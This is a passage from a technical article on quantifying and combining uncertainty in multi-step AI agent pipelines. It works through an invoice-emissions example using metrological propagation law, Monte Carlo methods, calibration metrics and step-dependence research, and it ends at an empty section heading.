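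Agreement between runs failed as a measure of uncertainty where the agent was usually wrong, which is where a firm would most want a warning. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of the telecoms tasks, so most comparisons were between one failed run and another. The AUROC for agreement between outcomes fell to 0.34.

Bouchard and Chauhan also ran a test closer to the level of a single step, in which they kept the record of a run fixed and had GPT-4o mini choose only its next action again. On the airline tasks, agreement between these choices predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.59. So a model can consistently choose the same next action in a run that fails.

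Results for larger models are not much better. Oh and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 once on each of the shop and telecoms tasks and averaged three scores over the turns of each run. AUROC was 0.47–0.65 for token probabilities, 0.47–0.66 for entropy over the possible next tokens, and 0.52–0.69 for stated confidence. Kimi-K2.5 completed 96.5% of the telecoms tasks, so its AUROC values there are based on only about four failures. On the telecoms tasks, average uncertainty fell more steeply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

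### Checking confidence along a run

Falling uncertainty in a failing run is hard to see if someone checks confidence only once, at the end. Lin and colleagues propose a metric that uses several checkpoints. At each one, the agent estimates the probability that the whole run will succeed. The metric, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), sorts these estimates into bins of similar confidence, from all runs and all checkpoints together. In each bin it takes the gap between the average estimate and the share of estimates that came from successful runs. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

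TC-ECE = Σ (nᵦ / n) × |success rateᵦ − average estimateᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of estimates in bin b and n is the total. Zero is perfect.

They tried it on four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had up to six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B had up to 50 steps to complete each household chore in a simulator called ALFWorld. The table also shows the average estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

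| Model and task | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.125 | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 0.248 | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | 0.209 | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | 0.650 | +30 | +83 |

All four were badly overconfident late in their runs, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. One reason is that runs still going near the step limit mostly fail, and the estimates don't fall enough to reflect this. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap rose at every step, from −17 points at the first to +32 at the sixth. Few runs lasted that long, so the late errors hardly affect the pooled score. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel when estimates from different steps fall into the same bin. Adjusting the estimates to match the pooled success rates cut Qwen's pooled score, TC-ECE, from 0.125 to 0.028 but left its late overconfidence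 almost unchanged.

Lin and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a baseline formula that predicts success from the step number alone. On the chores, the baseline predicted success much better, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, against 0.53 for the model's own estimates. For Llama's runs, the baseline scored 0.77 and the model's estimates scored 0.29, which is worse than chance. The step number works well because successful runs finish early. Runs on the easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs on the hardest type took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

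The step number carried little information on the questions, where most runs were about three steps long. Gemini's estimates ranked its runs better than the baseline did, but they were much worse calibrated. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to be sure of. Stated confidence may therefore help in one pipeline but not in another, so the firm has to compare it with the step number on its own tasks.

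On the questions, adjusting Qwen2.5-32B's estimates with 25 labelled runs usually improved their calibration, and using 200 almost always did, but neither made the estimates better at picking out failures. Llama's runs on the chores are an extreme case. After adjustment, the TC-ECE was below 0.001, the best of any method on those runs, but the AUROC was 0.50 because the adjustment had turned every estimate into roughly 11%.

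Lin and colleagues also checked the models' confidence in single steps, using the simulator's built-in planner to determine whether each step moved the agent further from its goal. Both models were underconfident about single steps, even late in runs when they were overconfident about the outcome, so a correction that suits one kind of confidence would make the other worse. Despite this general underconfidence, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama stated average confidences of 86% and 84% at the step where they made their first mistake.

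Metrics like AUROC and TC-ECE measure different properties, and Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that evaluations of agents often confuse a useful ranking with truthful probabilities. They propose a proper scoring rule for whole runs, which gives a forecaster the best expected score only if it reports the true probability at each point. A ranking is enough for the firm to choose which invoices the accountant should check first, but the firm needs the probabilities themselves to set a budget.

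### Confidence that breaks the rules of probability

Those probabilities also have to be consistent with one another, which calibration doesn't guarantee. An agent might read 60% of faint invoices correctly and give 60% confidence to any reading that someone shows it. It would be perfectly calibrated on its own readings, but it would give 60% to "140 litres" and 60% to "740 litres" on the same invoice, a total of 120%.

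Matta and colleagues looked for such contradictions in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. One test used two-part questions, such as who the mother of a certain film's director is. The model has to answer the second part to answer the whole question, so once it is told who the director is, it should be at least as confident about the second part as about the whole. They took 16 answers to each question and measured confidence as the share that agreed. On 31% of questions, the model was more confident about the whole than about the second part. Chance explains some of these reversals, since a share based on 16 answers can easily be off by 10 percentage points or more.

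They also tested the product rule, under which the probability of getting both parts right equals the probability of getting the first right times the probability of getting the second right given that the first is right. Confidence in the whole question differed from this product by 26 points on average, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Stated confidence did better on both tests, but only because the model gave nearly everything a confidence close to 100%, and the product of two such confidences is also close to 100%. When Matta and colleagues added up the model's stated confidence in different answers to the same question, the total missed 100% by about 500 percentage points on average. Stated confidence was also far worse calibrated, with a typical error of 78 points against 25 for agreement between answers. Agreement between answers was the best calibrated method they compared,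 but it was still often incoherent. Better calibration didn't always bring more coherence. Across six models, going from 4 to 16 answers per question reduced calibration error by 22% but made the confidence 16% more sensitive to the question's wording.

An incoherent score may be good enough for a single decision, such as whether to check an invoice, but it causes problems when a formula combines several scores. In the earlier example of the faint fuel label, the agent gave diesel 80% and petrol 20%, and the expected emissions were 2,620 kg. If it instead gave diesel 90% and petrol 60% when asked about each separately, the same formula would give 0.9 × 2,700 + 0.6 × 2,300 = 3,810 kg, far more than the invoice could produce with either fuel. Scaling the two scores down to 60% and 40% gives 2,540 kg, which is possible but not necessarily right. Scaling also doesn't fix scores that violate the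 product rule. For example, an agent might give 90% to finding the right invoice, 90% to reading it correctly once found, and 95% to having done both, when the first two imply 81%.

Counting cases avoids these contradictions because frequencies from a single set of cases always obey the rules of probability. For example, if the accountant checks 50 invoices with faint labels and finds 40 for diesel and 10 for petrol, the shares are 80% and 20%.

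## Combining uncertainties when the result is a number

Suppose one of the firm's invoices is for 12,000 litres of diesel. The standard uncertainty is 3% for the agent's reading of the litres and 2% for the emission factor of 2.7 kg per litre. The emissions come to 32,400 kg, and the firm needs a single standard uncertainty for that figure. Adding the percentages would give 5%, which is too high unless the two errors always rise and fall together. If the errors are unrelated, an overestimate of the litres will often coincide with an underestimate of the factor, and they will partly cancel.

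### The law of propagation of uncertainty

The GUM's formula for combining standard uncertainties is the law of propagation of uncertainty:

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the result and u(y) is its combined standard uncertainty. Each input xᵢ has a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ) and a sensitivity coefficient cᵢ, which is how much y changes per unit change in xᵢ, given by the partial derivative of the measurement model at the best estimates. The correlation coefficient r(xᵢ, xⱼ) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the errors in two inputs move together. The first sum has a term for every input, and the second has a term for every pair of inputs. The product u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the pair's covariance, which is zero if their errors are unrelated.

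For the bulk delivery, one more litre adds 2.7 kg to the result, so the sensitivity coefficient for the litres is 2.7. The standard uncertainty of the litres is 360, which contributes 2.7 × 360 = 972 kg. The factor's sensitivity coefficient is 12,000 and its standard uncertainty is 0.054 kg per litre, which contributes 648 kg. If the errors are unrelated, the combined standard uncertainty is √(972² + 648²), or about 1,170 kg, which is 3.6% of the result. When the model only multiplies its inputs, combining their percentage uncertainties directly gives the same figure. Here the litres have an uncertainty of 3% and the factor 2%, so the result has an uncertainty of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6%.

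Because the formula squares each contribution, the largest one dominates. Halving the uncertainty in the litres would reduce the combined figure from 3.6% to 2.5%, while halving the uncertainty in the factor would only reduce it to 3.2%. The firm should therefore improve how it reads the invoice before it looks for a better factor.

### Errors that move together

Suppose the supplier prints its own emission factor on the invoice, and the same model reads both numbers from the same page. If the scan makes the model misread digits as higher ones, both numbers may be too high. With a correlation of 0.5, the second sum adds 2 × 0.5 × 972 × 648 to the variance, and the combined standard uncertainty rises to about 1,410 kg, or 4.4%. With a correlation of 1, the uncertainty would be the full 5%.

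The firm can estimate the correlation by having the accountant check both numbers on a sample of such pages. A sample of forty pages would narrow a correlation of 0.5 only to between about 0.2 and 0.7. Across that range, the combined uncertainty would be between 4.0% and 4.6%, so even a rough estimate is much better than assuming zero.

Correlation matters far more when the agent adds up many invoices. Suppose the firm has 100 invoices of equal size, each with a 3% standard uncertainty in the litres. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the uncertainty of the total is 3%/√100, or 0.3%. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.1, the total's uncertainty is about 1%. If the model makes the same relative error on every invoice, the full 3% remains. The emission factor's 2% uncertainty also remains in full, because the same factor applies to every litre of diesel.

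### Where the straight-line approximation works

The law of propagation treats the measurement model as a straight line near the best estimates. The GUM's supplement on Monte Carlo methods (JCGM, 2008) sets out when this is valid. If the model is linear, as when the agent adds up litres, the law gives the right standard uncertainty without further conditions. If the model is curved, it has to be smooth near the best estimates, and the terms the approximation leaves out have to be negligible.

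Multiplication is slightly nonlinear, because the effect of an error in the litres depends on the factor. The law omits the term that accounts for this. Including it would raise the combined standard uncertainty for the bulk delivery by only 0.2 kg. If both inputs had uncertainties of 50%, the law would give a combined uncertainty of 71%, while the exact value would be 75%.

The law can also fail completely. JCGM describes an electrical calibration in which the result is the sum of two squared quantities. If the best estimate of both is zero, the function is flat there, so both sensitivity coefficients are zero. The law then gives a result of zero with no uncertainty, even though any error in either quantity would make the true result positive.

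An agent's decisions can also make the result jump. Suppose the emissions agent skips any delivery above 12,500 litres as a probable typing error. If the reading errors follow a bell curve, there is about an 8% chance that the agent reads more than 12,500 for a 12,000-litre delivery and counts its emissions as zero. A sensitivity coefficient calculated at 12,000 litres would not reveal this, because the model looks like a straight line there.

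### Sensitivity coefficients without a formula

Sensitivity coefficients don't require a formula for the later steps. The GUM also allows people to measure them by changing one input and holding the others constant. A developer can take a saved run, raise one step's output by its standard uncertainty, and rerun everything that follows. The developer then lowers the output by the same amount and reruns the later steps again. Half the difference between the two results is that input's contribution to the combined uncertainty. In the fuel example, 12,360 litres gives 33,372 kg and 11,640 litres gives 31,428 kg. Half the difference is 972 kg, the same as before, and dividing it by 360 litres recovers the coefficient of 2.7. (Planting much larger errors in the same way can help find a pipeline's weak steps.)

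The size of the change matters. If a later step rounds to whole tonnes, changing the litres by 0.1% has no effect on the result, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the result doesn't depend on the litres.

Randomness in the later steps means the measurement needs more reruns. Suppose their results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 500 kg, even with the same litres figure. Half the difference between one pair of runs then has a standard deviation of about 350 kg, more than a third of the 972 kg it is meant to measure. Averaging 25 pairs reduces this to about 70 kg but takes 50 reruns for a single input.

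An agent may also undo the change. If it rereads the invoice, finds 12,000 litres and corrects the planted 12,360, the measured sensitivity will be close to zero. That could be misleading, because a model that had misread the invoice in the first place might well misread it the same way again and leave the error in place.

### A wrong choice gives the result two peaks

Both errors so far have been small and continuous. Suppose that in 5% of runs the agent also picks the petrol factor, 2.3 kg per litre, although the fuel is diesel. The results cluster around two values, 32,400 kg for the right fuel and 27,600 kg for the wrong one. The mean across all runs is 32,160 kg.

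The overall spread follows from the law of total variance, the same rule that gave the variance for the faint fuel label. For a result Y that depends on an earlier outcome X, it is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

where E is an average and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the average variance within each outcome of X, and the second is the variance between the outcomes' averages.

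Here, X is the fuel the agent picks. The standard deviation is about 1,170 kg among runs with the right fuel and 1,000 kg among those with the wrong one, so the first term is about 1.35 million. The two averages are 4,800 kg apart, so the second term is 0.95 × 0.05 × 4,800², or about 1.09 million. The total is 2.44 million, which gives a standard deviation of about 1,560 kg.

An interval of two standard deviations around the mean runs from about 29,000 to 35,300 kg. If the small errors follow a bell curve, it contains about 95% of all runs, as someone used to laboratory results would expect. But it is wider than necessary for the runs with the right fuel, containing 99% of them, and it contains only 7% of the runs with the wrong fuel.

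A firm with only one run would not see this interval either. If the agent had picked petrol and combined the two small uncertainties correctly, it would report 27,600 kg with a standard uncertainty of 1,000 kg. The error would be 4,800 kg, almost five times the reported uncertainty.

Such a mistake therefore needs its own line in the report. The agent could state that the litres and the factor give a standard uncertainty of 1,170 kg, and that there is also a 5% chance of the wrong fuel, which would put the figure off by about 4,800 kg. The two need different responses, since someone can rule out the wrong fuel by quickly checking the invoice. A separate line is even more important for rarer mistakes. If the agent picked the wrong fuel in 1% of runs, the overall standard deviation would be about 1,260 kg, only slightly above the 1,170 kg without the mistake, but each wrong choice would still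 cause an error of the same size.

### Monte Carlo propagation

Monte Carlo propagation handles both curved models and separate branches. It requires a probability distribution for each input, rather than just a standard uncertainty. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The mean and standard deviation of the results give the estimate and its standard uncertainty. Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results, for example, gives a 95% interval. When inputs are correlated, the computer has to draw their values from a joint distribution.

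Monte Carlo propagation needs no sensitivity coefficients and doesn't assume that the result follows a bell curve. JCGM suggests that a million trials are often enough to get the length of a 95% interval right to one or two significant digits. For a simple model, that takes a few seconds on an ordinary computer. JCGM treats the method as the "gold standard" for checking the law of propagation. If the two methods agree closely enough for the purpose, the simpler law is acceptable.

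To account for the chance that the fuel is wrong, the firm can give the emission factor a distribution with two peaks. In each trial, the computer uses a factor near 2.7 with 95% probability and one near 2.3 otherwise, then multiplies it by a random value for the litres. A histogram of the results has a tall peak at 32,400 kg and a small one at 27,600 kg. JCGM requires a single peak only for finding the shortest interval with a given coverage, so the method remains valid for the mean, the standard deviation and an interval that leaves equal probability in each tail.

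The histogram is more useful for deciding what to do than that interval, which cuts off 2.5% at each end and runs from about 27,600 to 34,700 kg. The interval is correct, but its lower end falls in the middle of the small peak, so it includes half of the wrong-fuel runs and excludes the other half.

Giving up the simple law also makes an uncertainty budget less useful. Under the simple law, the squares of unrelated contributions in the budget add up to the combined variance, but with a strongly curved model they no longer do. JCGM suggests varying one input at a time over its whole distribution while fixing the others, which gives a sensitivity coefficient that accounts for the curvature. But it advises treating a budget for such a model as only a qualitative tool.

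### Rerunning the agent itself

The trials above rerun a multiplication. The firm could instead rerun the whole agent, and the results would include jumps like the skipped delivery without anyone having to specify them. But an agent is much slower than a formula. If each run took a minute and cost ten cents, a million runs would cost $100,000 and take almost two years to do one after another.

For slow models, JCGM allows 50 or 100 runs, on the assumption that the results follow a bell curve. That is usually enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 10%, but a bell curve would merge the two fuel peaks into one. A small number of runs can also miss a rare branch, just as 40 checked invoices can miss a rare misreading. A mistake that happens 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

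Reruns may also take different paths, whereas every trial in ordinary Monte Carlo propagation uses the same measurement model. If some runs read the litres from the invoice and others estimate them from the price, a single standard deviation mixes the two methods. If the log records which method each run used, the firm can group the runs by method and use the law of total variance to separate the variance between groups from the variance within them. If the variance between groups is larger, the choice of method contributes more to the spread than differences in how the agent applies it.

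As with repeated readings of one scan, the most serious limitation is that the spread leaves out any error that all the runs share, and adding more runs doesn't correct this. Suppose most of the 3% uncertainty in the litres comes from a misreading that the model repeats every time, and the part that varies is only 1.7%. The agent also looks up the same emission factor in every run, so the factor's 2% doesn't appear in the spread. The spread would therefore give a standard uncertainty of 1.7%, or about 550 kg, when the right figure is 1,170 kg.

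Where there is a written measurement model, it is therefore better to run the Monte Carlo trials on that, with error distributions from hand-checked invoices and published tolerances. Those distributions include errors the AI model tends to repeat, because the accountant compared its readings with the actual pages. The firm can then check the result with a modest number of agent reruns. If the reruns vary more than the measurement model predicts, the measurement model is missing something, such as a second method or a decision that abruptly changes the result. If they vary less, the runs may simply share errors.

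### A chain of learned models in particle physics

Physicists have tried to measure how uncertainty moves through ACORN, a chain of learned models that reconstructs the paths of particles from "hits", the points where they leave energy in a detector. ACORN first builds a graph of possible links between hits. A neural network called the Filter scores the links and drops those below a threshold, and a second network scores the rest. Finally, a fixed set of rules joins the links into tracks.

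Péron, Calafiura and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN*, estimated the uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network (here 10%) on each run to imitate the different versions that training could have produced. They ran each stage 100 times on simulated collisions.

If X is the Filter's output and Y is the second network's score for a link, the law of total variance splits the variance of Y into E[Var(Y | X)], which the second network adds, and Var(E[Y | X]), which it inherits from the Filter. (The paper's theory section swaps the two labels, but its experiments separate the terms correctly.) To measure the inherited part, the team passed 100 versions of the Filter's output through one fixed second network. To measure the added part, they fixed the Filter's output and varied the second network. The two parts were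 roughly equal, so testing only the second network would have missed about half of the uncertainty in its scores.

Little of the upstream uncertainty reached the end of the pipeline. ACORN reconstructed about 94.4% of the particles, and the uncertainty changed that share by only about 0.05%. Péron and colleagues take this as a sign that the pipeline is robust. However, the share is an average over tens of thousands of particles, so many individual tracks could change from one run to the next without affecting it much. The second network's scores were also badly calibrated, but correcting them raised the share only to 94.5%. The team had chosen suitable thresholds for the rules in each case, and a threshold can work well even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities.

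Péron and colleagues wanted an equation that would give the uncertainty after one model from the uncertainty before it, but using the law of total variance requires knowing how the mean and variance of the next model's output depend on its input. Nobody can write these functions down for a neural network. A simple power law would have made the problem manageable, but the measurements didn't follow one.

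Another difficulty was that the Filter changes the next network's input. A link that narrowly passes the threshold in one run may disappear in the next, and its absence affects the scores of the links around it. The team calculated each link's spread only from the runs in which it survived, so a link that survived 47 times out of 100 got a standard deviation based on 47 scores, which leaves out the uncertainty about whether the link would be there at all. An emissions agent that finds an invoice in only 47 of 100 runs would have the same problem, because the spread of its 47 readings would not account for the 53 runs in which the invoice's litres were missing from the total.

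They did not study the uncertainty of the first stage, which builds the graph, because it isn't clear what the standard deviation of a graph would be. They mention that this stage could output a number for every possible link instead of a list of links, but they don't know how they would then follow the uncertainty through the later stages. An agent's search for invoices also produces a list, and a firm could similarly ask for the probability that each file belongs in the total.

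## Combining chances of success when each step is right or wrong

When each step is either right or wrong, people often multiply the steps' chances of success to find the chance that the whole run succeeds. If the emissions task takes ten steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the run's chance of success is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that the run needs every one of them, and that the agent can't repair a failed step. Under the same assumptions, if each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of success falls to s after H steps, where

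H = ln s / ln p

A run has an even chance of success at about 34 steps if each step is 98% accurate, and at about 690 steps if each is 99.9% accurate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this formula to show how much longer tasks can get when step accuracy improves slightly.

### What the step rates leave open

If the firm knows only that each of the ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed could be anything from 80% to 98%. Suppose each step fails in 2 of 100 runs. If all the failures fall in the same two runs, the other 98 succeed. If no two failures share a run, 20 runs fail and 80 succeed. The range widens with more steps. For 50 steps at 98%, multiplying the success rates gives 36%, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 98%.

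For two steps, knowing the correlation ρ between their successes is enough to find the answer:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the agent finds the right invoice 90% of the time and reads the litres correctly 90% of the time. If the two steps are independent, both succeed 81% of the time. If their successes have a correlation of 0.3, multiplying it by the two steps' standard deviations (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) adds 0.027, which raises the chance that both succeed to 83.7%. Each step still fails in 10 runs out of 100, but both fail in about 3.7 of those 100 runs instead of one, so fewer runs contain an error.

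Positive correlation between steps therefore makes the product of their success probabilities too low an estimate of the run's chance of success. When the agent adds up litres, though, correlated errors make the total less certain. The effects differ because a run that needs every step fails whether one step fails or two.

Success can be correlated across steps because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose nine out of ten jobs involve clean records, on which the agent never fails. On the rest, each step independently succeeds 80% of the time. The average step then succeeds 98% of the time. If all steps were independent at that rate, ten steps would all succeed in 82% of jobs, but here they all succeed in 91%. The 91% average is far too high for a firm with messy records, whose run has an 11% chance of success.

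### Calibrated steps and miscalibrated runs

This problem remains even when the confidence score for each step is perfectly calibrated, as Lin and colleagues show with a fair coin. Suppose both steps of a run succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. An agent that gives each step 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying its two scores gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the scores are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

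Multiplication gives the right answer if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Let qₖ be the chance that step k succeeds given that all the steps before it succeeded. The chance R that every step succeeds is then exactly

R = q₁q₂ … qₙ

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the steps depend on one another. In the invoice example, the agent reads the litres correctly 90% of the time overall but 93% of the time when it has found the right invoice. It finds the right invoice 90% of the time, so it gets both steps right 0.90 × 0.93 = 83.7% of the time. With the mixture of clean and messy jobs, q rises from 98% at the first step to 99.7% at the tenth, because most of the messy jobs have already failed.

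Estimating these probabilities requires many test runs with every step labelled, and the estimate for each step can use only the runs that have not failed before it. If half of 100 runs have failed by the end of step 20, only 50 remain for estimating step 21. A firm with that many labelled runs could also estimate R directly from the share that succeeded.

Lin and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong the plain product can be. If pₖ is the overall success rate of step k, then

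|R − p₁p₂ … pₙ| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + … + |qₙ − pₙ|

and each gap on the right is

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that all the earlier steps succeeded, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and the success of step k. For the two invoice steps, the limit is 3 percentage points and the actual error is 2.7.

The limit becomes less useful as runs get longer. The last square root is 1/3 when 90% of runs are still free of failures, and 3 when only 10% are. The formula also adds the gaps at full size, although each gap has a smaller effect on R because it is multiplied by the other steps' chances. If q and p are both around 90% over 20 steps, a constant correlation of 0.13 is enough to push the limit above 100 percentage points, which is too large to be informative.

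### What counts as a correct step

All of these figures depend on how the firm defines a correct step. It can judge each step by its own goal, such as whether the agent opened the folder it meant to open. The coin example uses this kind of definition. The firm can also call a step correct if the run can still succeed afterwards. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps are correct. The coin example in which the run never succeeds no longer works, because a first step that meets its own goal but guarantees that the second will fail now counts as wrong.

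However, judging a step this way during a run requires estimating the reliability of the whole run. Checking whether a step met its own goal is much easier, but the firm then has to measure how the steps depend on one another.

### How strongly steps depend on one another

Lin and colleagues first measured this dependence with chains of four unrelated questions, which Qwen2.5-32B answered either in one conversation or in separate ones. They used school maths problems and trivia, with 150 chains for each of the four combinations of question type and conversation setup. The errors were correlated only when the model answered maths problems in one conversation, and the correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.16. One weak positive result out of four could be due to chance. The design also made strong dependence unlikely, since no question used the answer to another.

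These chains are more useful for comparing the effects of dependence and overconfidence. When the model answered four maths problems in one conversation, it got them all right 42% of the time. Multiplying its actual success rates gave 37%, so ignoring dependence made the estimate 5 points too low. Multiplying its stated confidences gave 84%. A firm that multiplies an agent's stated confidences may therefore greatly overestimate the chance of success, even though positive dependence makes the product of the actual success rates too low.

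Dependence was clearer in ALFWorld, the household simulator, where each action changes what the agent can do next. Differences in difficulty between games would produce a correlation by themselves, so Lin and colleagues ran most games several times and compared runs of the same game. The table shows the correlation between a step being correct and all earlier steps being correct, under three definitions, with 95% intervals.

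| A step is correct if it | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't move away from the goal | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| is an action the simulator allows | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.24) | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.33) |
| moves closer to the goal | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.48) | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.40) |

The loosest definition shows almost no dependence. For Llama, it counts 96% of steps as correct, which leaves few failures to correlate. The stricter definitions show clear positive dependence in both models.

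Even a weak correlation adds up over a long run. Under the loosest definition, multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's step rates predicts that 49% of runs have no wrong step in the first 20, but 62% actually do. At 50 steps, the prediction is 14% and the actual figure is 27%. Between 20 and 50 steps, the theoretical limit on the error grows from 23 to 76 points, while the actual error stays at about 13. Differences in difficulty probably cause part of this error, since the correlation is 0.08 when runs of different games are pooled and 0.04 within games.

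### The half-life of an agent

For many tasks, nobody has a list of steps or their success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model that needs neither. It measures the length of a task by how long a human takes to do it, and assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes if it hasn't failed already. This chance is the hazard rate. A constant hazard gives the agent a half-life h, like a radioactive atom, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

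S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. It reaches 80% success on tasks of about 19 minutes and 99% on tasks of 52 seconds. This is the product rule with minutes of human working time in place of steps. Ord thought the model's rough fit to the data suggested that tasks consist of many necessary parts and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

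The data came from the research organisation METR, which tested agents mainly on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than those on which they succeed half the time. With a constant hazard, the tasks would be about three times shorter.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k), where c sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for humans.

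The choice of curve makes little difference near 50% success but a large one at high reliability. Under a Weibull curve with k at 0.6, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks reaches 99% only on tasks of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% task length is about 20 times longer. Neither curve therefore gives a dependable task length for 99% reliability.

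### Does the hazard really fall during a task?

If the hazard fell during a task, an agent that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves can't establish such a fall, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. In the earlier example of clean and messy jobs, the failure rate among surviving runs falls from 2% at the first step to 0.3% at the tenth, although it never changes within any one job. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within each task, which includes a constant or rising hazard. When he simulated tasks of mixed difficulty with a constant hazard, the fitted k was 0.53.

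Running each task more than once gives better evidence of how the hazard changes within a task. Two runs of a task have twice the total hazard of one. If the hazard is constant within tasks, both runs of a one-hour task should succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the single task with the same success rate is shorter than two hours, and if the hazard falls, it is longer. This comparison assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute.

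Zhao applied it to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard. The main analysis suggested a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the older release and nine of the ten strongest in the newer one. But when he used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, this result held for only three of the five and none of the ten.

Any claim about what happens within a task also assumes that the beginning of a long task is as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. The assumption also failed in three later experiments, one with a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The largest part of the effect came from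 the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

The tasks were artificial and didn't involve agents, but they reveal another weakness in the product rule. A success rate per step measured in a short test may be too high for a longer job. If the emissions agent reads 98% of invoices correctly in batches of ten, the firm can't assume it will do as well with all 100 in one prompt. Splitting the job may help. When Zhao gave the model the second half of the 48-step task as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the model's error rate returned to about the level for short tasks. An agent's own intermediate result could be wrong, so the firm would need to check it before starting the next part.

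### Retries and self-correction

The product rule and the half-life model both treat a run as lost once something goes wrong. Suppose instead that the agent reads an invoice correctly in 90% of attempts, makes a mistake that it notices in 8%, and makes one that it misses in 2%. If it tries again whenever it notices a mistake, its chance r of ending up with the right figure satisfies

r = 0.90 + 0.08r

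so r is 0.90/0.92, or about 98%. For ten such steps, independent of one another, retries raise the chance that all succeed from 35% to 80%.

This is a small example of an absorbing Markov chain. In such a chain, the agent moves between intermediate states until it reaches success or failure, and each move depends only on the agent's current state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits these chains to records of agent runs, checks how well they fit, and calculates the chance of success within a given number of steps. It leaves tests on the raw records of the agent benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench for future work.

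The invoice calculation is optimistic because it uses the same 90% chance of success for every attempt, although misreadings tend to recur. If the one retry succeeds only 45% of the time, the chance of getting the right figure is 93.6% instead of 98%.

METR's paper found that a newer model was much better than an early version of GPT-4 at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. Self-correction might also explain why humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was above 20%. Ord notes that a mixture of more and less able people could produce the same pattern.

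Recovering from a mistake uses up steps, even when the recovery succeeds. Lin and colleagues looked at ALFWorld runs in which an agent moved away from its goal at least once. In about 60% of them, the agent later got back to where it had been, as measured by the number of steps still needed. Yet only 10% of these runs succeeded for Qwen3.5-9B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that the agents spent too many of their 50 allowed steps recovering, although harder games could also explain some of the failures. A success rate measured with one step limit may therefore not hold under another, so the firm should test its agent with the limit it will have in actual use.

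## Finding where errors begin and how far they spread

The firm can use the emission factor's published tolerance and sensitivity coefficient to calculate how much the factor contributes to the uncertainty budget. For a step that either works or fails, such as the search for invoices, the firm needs to know how many wrong totals the step causes. Researchers who study compound AI systems, which combine several models and tools, find this out by labeling failed runs with the step that went wrong, replacing one step's output with the right answer, or planting an error and following it through the later steps.

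### Labelling failed runs

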